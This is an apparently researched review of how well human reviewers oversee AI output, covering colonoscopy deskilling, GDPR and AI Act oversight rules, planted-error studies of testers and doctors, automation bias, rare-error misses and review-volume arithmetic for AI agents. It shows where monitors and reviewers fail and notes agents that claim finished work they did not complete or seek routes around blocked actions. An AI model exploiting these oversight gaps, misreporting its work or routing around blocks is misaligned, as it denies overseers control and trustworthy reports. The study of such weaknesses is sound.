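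*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

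| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. They seemed to keep some of the improvement after it was removed, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. This remaining improvement nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. Neither group showed a significant loss or gain of skill after the software was removed.

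This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28 percent to about 23 is still within the statistical uncertainty. The software hadn't increased their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which account for some of the benefit of AI, so a doctor could get worse at spotting those without affecting the figures.

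Neither study measured how well doctors notice what the software misses, which is the skill that oversight requires, though doctors who find fewer growths alone are probably worse at that too. The benefits of AI may also outweigh a loss of unaided skill. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a larger change than the Polish decline. A hospital with reliable software could still find more adenomas overall, and the lost skill would matter mainly when the software was unavailable or wrong.

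### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. Read literally, the article no longer applies once an employee has clicked "approve". Green argues that this gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing.

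Regulators have tried to stop organisations from using a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator said in 2020 that a decision isn't exempt just because somebody has "rubberstamped" it. Both expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

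Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The test is whether the reviewer took a real part in the decision, so a conscientious reviewer who misses most of the errors could still pass. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest significant ones and get a human to intervene.

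Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this includes watching for anomalies, interpreting the output, overriding it and intervening. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

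Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

None of these laws makes an organisation prove that its reviewers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest, because one could measure whether oversight is effective, but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't prescribe a test with known mistakes. Being aware of automation bias may not help much either. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. A £40 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 or risky enough for Article 14, so the shop can decide how seriously to take the review.

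### Reasons to keep the reviewer anyway

A named reviewer gives a customer someone to appeal to, and that person can be asked to explain the decision. Removing reviewers because they miss errors would take away both. The critics accept much of this. Green says that letting algorithms operate alone is not the answer, and Elish thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way.

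The argument is strongest for someone who hears complaints and has the time and power to change the result, and weaker for an employee who approves 1,000 refunds a day. Appeals also can't replace checks made in advance. Green points out that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know they can ask for a review or lack the means to do it.

Another reply is that a poor reviewer is better than none. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 50 wrong refunds a day and the reviewer stops only ten. The shop still benefits, provided that the reviewer doesn't also hold up too many good refunds. But suppose the shop, because it relies on the reviewer, launches a worse agent than it otherwise would have, one that proposes 100 wrong refunds a day. At the same catch rate of 20 percent, 80 wrong refunds go out, compared with 50 from the better agent with no reviewer.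 Green's argument depends on organisations behaving like this, and neither he nor his critics have good figures on how often they do.

Bad review may also result from poor design. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Elish writes that the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generators, and that the reading the operators relied on was misleading. A better control room might have prevented the mistake, and better screens might help people who review AI agents. Green agrees that some improvement is likely but doubts that design or training can fully solve the problem. He adds that even a perfect reviewer couldn't justify an unjust use of technology, such as police surveillance that violates people's rights.

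### What the critics would require instead

Green proposes that public agencies assume human oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show that the one it has chosen is accurate and fair. It must also test whether people can oversee the algorithm, first with ordinary volunteers, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency could use the algorithm to advise staff only if the tests showed that it improved people's decisions. After launch, the agency would record when staff overrule the algorithm.

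The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. A shop has no council to ask, but it could still run the same test before launch by slipping 50 refunds it knows are wrong into the employees' queue and counting how many they stop.

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm handle most decisions that follow clear rules, and leave those that need judgement mainly to people. A reliable agent could then handle a return on day 12, but staff would take the lead on the cracked wedding present returned on day 34.

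Reviewers would also need real freedom to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to choose reviewers who understand the work and don't benefit from approving it, and to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. An employee who has to clear one refund a minute is able to refuse it but has little time to find a reason to. They also recommend regular work without AI to preserve skills, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They acknowledge that these tests are workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff.

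Finally, the critics would place more responsibility on the organisation. Green argues that leaders who adopt a flawed system without evidence that staff can oversee it shouldn't be allowed to blame those staff later, although he wouldn't excuse staff from all responsibility. Elish suggests rethinking safety certification. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, so it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if the handover makes a mistake likely. Certifying the machine and its operator together would expose that problem. In the shop, people investigating a wrong refund would then first ask why the approval screen showed only one of the customer's two orders and who set the target of one refund a minute, and only afterwards ask why the employee pressed "approve".

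## Whether reviewers catch errors

A shop can't tell from its own records whether an employee catches wrong refunds, because the records show only the ones the employee stopped. A planted-error test, like the one with 50 known wrong refunds in the employees' queue, also shows how many they miss. Researchers have run such tests on people who approve an agent's commands and on doctors who work with AI advice. In most of these tests, the reviewers missed more errors than they caught.

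### One dangerous command per session

For its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

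The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
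| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode's checker and the tester, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the checker stopped alone. The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2 percent of those it let through, perhaps because those commands looked more innocent to both. This is discouraging if a person is supposed to catch what a checker misses, but someone who sees only a handful of requests a day might read them more carefully than these testers did.

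The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could a difference between the testers, if the ones who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose the moment for the swap. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

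With this many testers, the true rate is probably between 12 and 16 percent. A bigger concern is that the testers may have had no reason to care. The code wasn't theirs, and they could reasonably assume that nobody would let a paid study destroy anything important. Programmers working on their own computers have more to lose.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how much judgement went into the 143 refusals. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject about 3 percent of requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, which means some of them were reading the commands. If they refused 13 percent of harmless commands too, they couldn't tell the dangerous commands from the harmless ones.

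The comparison probably also overstates how well auto mode performs, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode missed 17 percent of the real overreach in Anthropic's March figures and 81 percent of the unauthorised actions in the independent test on ambiguous permissions. Neither test measured how people would have done on the same actions. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison.

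The experiment is still convincing evidence about people who click through requests in the middle of other work, as many programmers do when they use an agent. It is much weaker evidence about an employee whose whole job is to check refunds, or an engineer who stops to read a deletion command before it runs on a live system.

### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Doctors who answer patients' messages are closer to that employee, because they know the subject and are responsible for the reply. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits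 removed the errors.

On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one of the 20 doctors fixed all four. Each wrong draft was missed by at least 13 doctors, and the average was only slightly above 13. The four errors must therefore have been about equally hard to find, so a single very hard case doesn't explain the low catch rate.

In a survey, 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75 percent that they were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 doctors had let at least one error through. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether the agent's work is reliable could get equally reassuring answers even when the reviewers are missing errors.

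The study was small and took place in one hospital system. The doctors reviewed simulated messages, and with their own patients they might remember something that contradicted the draft. The summary doesn't report how often they made needless changes to good drafts. Still, a third is a low catch rate for people who knew the subject and had the whole text in front of them. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong, as with the kettle refund.

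### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

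Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for doctors given flawed advice. Their top diagnosis was right 90.5 percent of the time with error-free advice and 76.1 percent of the time with flawed advice.

The scores average all six cases, three of which had good advice, so they don't measure how often the doctors caught errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, and all the cases were about equally hard, the doctors would have given the right diagnosis in roughly 54 to 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice, compared with about 90 percent otherwise. The 54 percent figure uses the researchers' adjusted difference between the groups.

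Twenty hours of training didn't solve the problem in this trial, but it may have helped. Sánchez points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones that AI systems make. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a system's own mistakes. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical sources it cited. The doctors judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

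CORA helped overall, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6 percent of the time. That seems much better than the one-third of errors that Biro's doctors caught.

But the 64.6 percent leaves out questions that the doctor had already got wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors were right in 48 of these before they saw its answer and in 31 afterwards. They therefore ended with the right answer in 34 percent of the decisions where CORA was wrong, almost the same share as in Biro's experiment. Of the 61 wrong final answers, 44 were on questions where the doctor didn't know the answer to begin with, and 17 were due to deference to CORA.

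The doctors were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought that no cited source supported CORA's wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought that at least one did (eight of 23). The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been the most plausible ones. Even so, a reviewer who checks the evidence can approve an error if the evidence appears to support it.

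### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias has causes besides laziness. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites an explanation that the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues based on aviation research. They argued that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information, or to work through all the information they have. If so, a wrong suggestion can be worse than none, because people may stop looking when they might have found the right answer.

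An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
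|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but even they followed it into error more than half the time. When the suggestions were right, all three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that judged its staff only on those cases could not tell who would catch a mistake.

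The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in a product that hospitals would buy, and no patient depended on the readings. But the effect occurs with real products too. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some of those patients received drugs they didn't need.

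People can also assume that anything a machine doesn't flag is fine. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors. Agent designs that call a person only when a checker raises a flag invite the same assumption.

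Telling reviewers to be suspicious of AI may not help much. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy by a similar amount. The doctors may have given the advice a lot of weight, as people normally do when a question is hard.

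*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently. By this account, a refund reviewer with both kettle orders on the screen should defer less than one who has to open another program to find them. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong outputs more often, which fits the mammogram results.

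Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues did not defer blindly to CORA. Those who were wrong adopted its right answer in 64.3 percent of cases, and those who were right kept their answer about as often when CORA was wrong. If they had deferred blindly, the first figure would have been closer to 100 percent and the second closer to zero.

### Why rare errors get through

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even with no machine advising them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

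The effect can be more extreme outside the laboratory. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found the effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so training doesn't remove it.

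Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses may be slips by people who get into a rhythm of answering "no", in which case letting them change their last answer would correct those misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

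Whatever its cause, the effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was a series of short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they made people more willing to say "yes" and not necessarily better at spotting targets.

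As an agent improves, its reviewer gets worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose the shop improves its agent until only five of 1,000 refunds are wrong instead of 50. The employee now sees one bad refund in 200 and will probably miss a larger share of the bad ones. The customer and the shop are still better off because fewer errors get through in total, though the reviewer deserves less of the credit. In Wolfe's experiment, 1,000 pictures at the higher rate would contain 500 tools, and people would miss 35 of them. At the lower rate, they would miss three out of ten.

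The effect also means that most planted-error tests overstate how well reviewers catch errors in daily work. Errors appeared in 22 percent of the drafts in Biro's experiment, 30 percent of the later mammograms in Dratsch's, and half of the cases that Qazi's second group saw. If an agent goes wrong once in 1,000 actions, the people who approve its work may do considerably worse than those doctors. Anthropic's test, with one dangerous command per session, was closer to real conditions in this respect. The size of the effect for text is uncertain, because searching a picture differs from reading a refund request.

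### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A catch rate leaves out the harm reviewers do when they change correct output. In the AMIE simulation, the physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better. A fuller test compares how well the person and the AI do working together with how well each does working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from very different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

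g = c × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary, and c is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A g of 0.5 means the pair did better than the baseline by half a standard deviation, and a negative g means it did worse.

| What the pair is compared with | g | 95% range |
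|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

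On average, human-AI pairs clearly beat people working alone, but they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better in each experiment. If accuracy were all that mattered, the best choice in an average experiment would have been to use only the stronger of the two.

The pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the more accurate of the two. In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. With the same screen and an equally accurate AI, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the pair 69 percent, still below the AI's 73. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the effect of experience among the radiologists.

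If the person and the AI had made mistakes independently in the hotel task, at least one of them would have been right about 88 percent of the time. The pair missed most of that possible improvement because someone had to choose between two answers without knowing which was correct. The same calculation gives 95 percent for the bird task, and the pair came close to it.

The result for creating content is promising but too uncertain to establish a gain, because it comes from only 34 comparisons. The average for decisions is more relevant to approval gates, where the reviewer chooses yes or no.

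Most of these experiments used older forms of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Even so, the two analyses found the same pattern in largely separate sets of studies.

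In the newer set of studies, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers warn that studies with this division of labour may differ from the others in other ways, which could explain the better results. Supporters of handoff want the same arrangement, but in these experiments the organisers or participants divided the work, whereas an agent in a shop would have to recognise for itself which cases to pass on.

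In a trial by Goh and colleagues, fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. According to Sánchez, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The researchers didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from a model that outscored them.

These averages aren't enough to decide whether to keep a reviewer, because they weight mistakes the way the experimenters scored them. In practice, one deleted database can do more harm than hundreds of needless delays. An employee who slightly lowers the agent's accuracy on ordinary refunds could still be worth having if they stop one mistaken refund of £60,000. But the studies do undermine the assumption that adding a person always improves the result. Pairs did worst when the agent was better at the task than the person checking it, and that becomes more common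 as agents improve.

### Catch rates side by side

| Task | Reviewer | Type of error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Rating mammograms with a suggestion | 27 radiologists | 12 wrong suggestions in 40 | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Editing replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | Four wrong drafts in 18 | About 33% |
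| Answering dermatology questions | 46 dermatology doctors | CORA's own wrong answers | 34%, or 65% where the doctor had been right |
| Reading mammograms with prompts | 10 screening readers | Cancers the AI failed to mark | 39%, against 71% without AI |
| Diagnosing written cases | 22 doctors with AI training | Wrong advice in three cases of six | Roughly 54% to 62%, estimated |
| Reading electrocardiograms | Clinicians | Wrong computer diagnosis | About 75% |
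| Searching pictures, with no AI | Laboratory volunteers | A tool in 1% or 50% of pictures | 70% or 93% |

Some of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. In the medical studies, a doctor who distrusted the AI but then made a different mistake usually counts as a miss, although a reviewer at an approval gate only has to say no. The testers had that easier job and did worst. They were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous, so their low rate probably has more to do with attention than with skill. Approval requests interrupted the testers' work, whereas the doctors' main task was to judge the case.

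Having access to the evidence seems to help reviewers. A clinician who doubts a computer's reading of an electrocardiogram can look at the tracing itself, and the AMIE reviewers, who had the transcript, consistently corrected invented details. But access isn't enough by itself, since the testers who missed the danger in the command could read every word of it. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion had an opinion of their own to defend, but none of these experiments tested the effect of answering first while keeping everything else the same.

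The employee in the earlier refund example, who caught 80 percent of the errors, was very good by these standards. If the employee caught only a third, 33 of the shop's 50 wrong refunds would go out each day. The employee might do better than the doctors, because counting kettles is easier than diagnosing a rash, but the shop would have to plant some wrong refunds to find out.

Even that test would miss errors that are visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so even careful review of each one would not have shown them how often the program was wrong.

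## Whether review keeps up with the volume of agent work

The doctors and testers in those experiments each had a manageable number of items to judge. Staff who oversee agents may have far more, because agents can run all night and in parallel. The number of errors they stop then depends on how much they have time to read, as well as on what they notice.

### A day with 50,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 50,000 actions a day and 50 of them are harmful. Reading each action for 30 seconds would take about 417 hours a day, enough to occupy 52 people full-time for eight hours each. If these reviewers did no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, they would stop about seven of the 50 harmful actions.

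Now suppose the company adds an automated checker that lets through 17 percent of overreaching actions and blocks 0.4 percent of acceptable ones, the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March. The checker flags 41 or 42 of the harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so staff have about 241 to read, which takes 20 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers recognise 90 percent of the flagged harmful actions, they stop about 37.

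But a 90 percent catch rate is optimistic. In the experiments where the AI's output was wrong, the best rate was about 75 percent, and most were far lower.

| What staff read | Harmful actions they recognise | Actions to read | Hours a day | Harmful actions stopped, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for 30 seconds | 13.6% | 50,000 | 417 | 7 |
| Flagged actions, for five minutes | 90% | 241 | 20 | 37 |
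| Flagged actions, for five minutes | 50% | 241 | 20 | 21 |
| Flagged actions, for five minutes | 34% | 241 | 20 | 14 |
| Flagged actions, for five minutes | 13.6% | 241 | 20 | 6 |
| Flagged actions, with a much worse checker | 90% | 9,900 | 825 | 9 |

The better checker cuts review time by about 95 percent no matter how well staff read the flagged actions, but they stop many more harmful ones only if they read well. They are more likely to do so than someone who reads every action, because about one flagged action in six is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. They also have ten times as long to look at each action.

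The last row uses the error rates that Ji and colleagues found when they tested auto mode on requests with ambiguous permissions. Auto mode allowed 81 percent of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8 percent of authorised ones. At those rates, staff would spend twice as long on flagged actions as they would have spent skimming everything, and stop only two more harmful actions. The test was deliberately hard, so a real company would probably do better.

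The table also assumes that a flagged action goes ahead if the reviewer approves it. If flagged actions stay blocked instead, the checker stops all 41 or 42 harmful ones without a reviewer, but it also stops 200 harmless ones. A reviewer would then mainly release harmless actions, and each harmful one released by mistake would make the result worse. Auto mode is closer to this, because a blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task without anyone reading the refusal.

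### How many checks it takes to see a rare error

In the example, the checker misses eight or nine harmful actions a day. Staff can find these only by reading actions the checker allowed. They can't read every allowed action, so they would have to read a random sample.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a randomly chosen action has a 99.9 percent chance of being harmless. The chance that *n* independent checks all turn up nothing harmful is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful action, that number has to fall to 5 percent:

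n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A reviewer must check about 3,000 random actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of an error that occurs once in 1,000 actions. For other rare errors, the number of checks needed is about three divided by the error rate. If 3,000 random checks find no errors, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

Harmful actions are rarer among those the checker has allowed, at about one in 5,900. Staff would need to check about 17,600 of these actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one. At five minutes per check, that would take a full-time reviewer about nine months. This also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful action they see. A reviewer who recognises only a third of them would need three times as many checks.

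A small sample is especially unreliable for judging the checker itself. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would typically contain two of the defects, so the checker's measured catch rate would be 100 percent if it caught both and 50 percent if it missed one. One alternative is to take equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then weight the results by how common each kind is. The company would need to know in advance which items are defective, so it would have to use past mistakes or planted ones.

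A company can estimate how often its agents go wrong by reading a sample of their work. Sampling doesn't stop most of the errors, because the company reads only a small part of the work, usually after the agents have acted.

### What people do when there is too much to approve

An organisation without enough staff for hundreds of hours of review can spend less time on each item. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied, after software had picked out the claims. Cigna disputed the report. An average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file. At that speed, one person could approve all 50,000 actions in the example in under 17 hours, and the log would show a human decision for each action.

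Programmers who use Claude Code set their own pace, and they approve nearly every request. They refused 7 percent of requests in Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 3 percent in the August figures. Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, or users may have read less carefully, and the approval rates can't show which.

Users also wrote standing rules so that Claude Code would stop asking for permission. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allowed terminal commands in advance. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't say whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Either way, many users had given the agent far broader permission than they would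 have given by approving any single request.

These users may still have been supervising the agent in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an analysis of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with experience of around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes the company's description of the change as a "steady accumulation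 of trust".

That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent, so a high rate of automatic approval doesn't prove neglect. But an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. In 32 percent of interruptions, people were supplying Claude with missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough to carry on alone. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, so each work step offers more chances to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

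Longer runs are also harder to watch. The median work step in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Oversight was also less common on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to find. Among businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude, 67 percent of the agent's tool uses on complex tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 87 percent on simple ones.

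### How experienced developers ration their attention

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it and reviewed its results. A higher volume of agent work adds more to some of these tasks than to others. A developer can write a rule against touching the live database once, and it will apply to the next 10,000 actions. Planning takes time for each task, however many steps the task has. Monitoring and review take longer with every extra action or line of code. Developers who supervise several agents therefore have good reason to do more of the oversight in advance, even though they can't foresee every mistake.

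The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated it as correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This shortcut makes sense because a computer can rerun the same tests on every change in minutes. But tests detect only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and the researchers cite studies of agent-written fixes that passed their tests and still didn't work. In the kettle case, a test that checks whether the refund matches the price on the order would pass, even though the agent had opened the wrong order.

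Relying on the agent's own decision that a task is finished is even less safe. In a set of 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work every time but solved only 44 percent of its tasks, according to an independent check.

Interviews can't show how often developers used such shortcuts or how many errors got through as a result. The participants were also unusually experienced. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

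### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how code review changed at a software company that was trying to double its output. In June 2025, the chief technology officer gave engineers 12 months to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

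| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI caused only part of this rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is about 1.5 times. The total increase mattered more for reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and they were longer.

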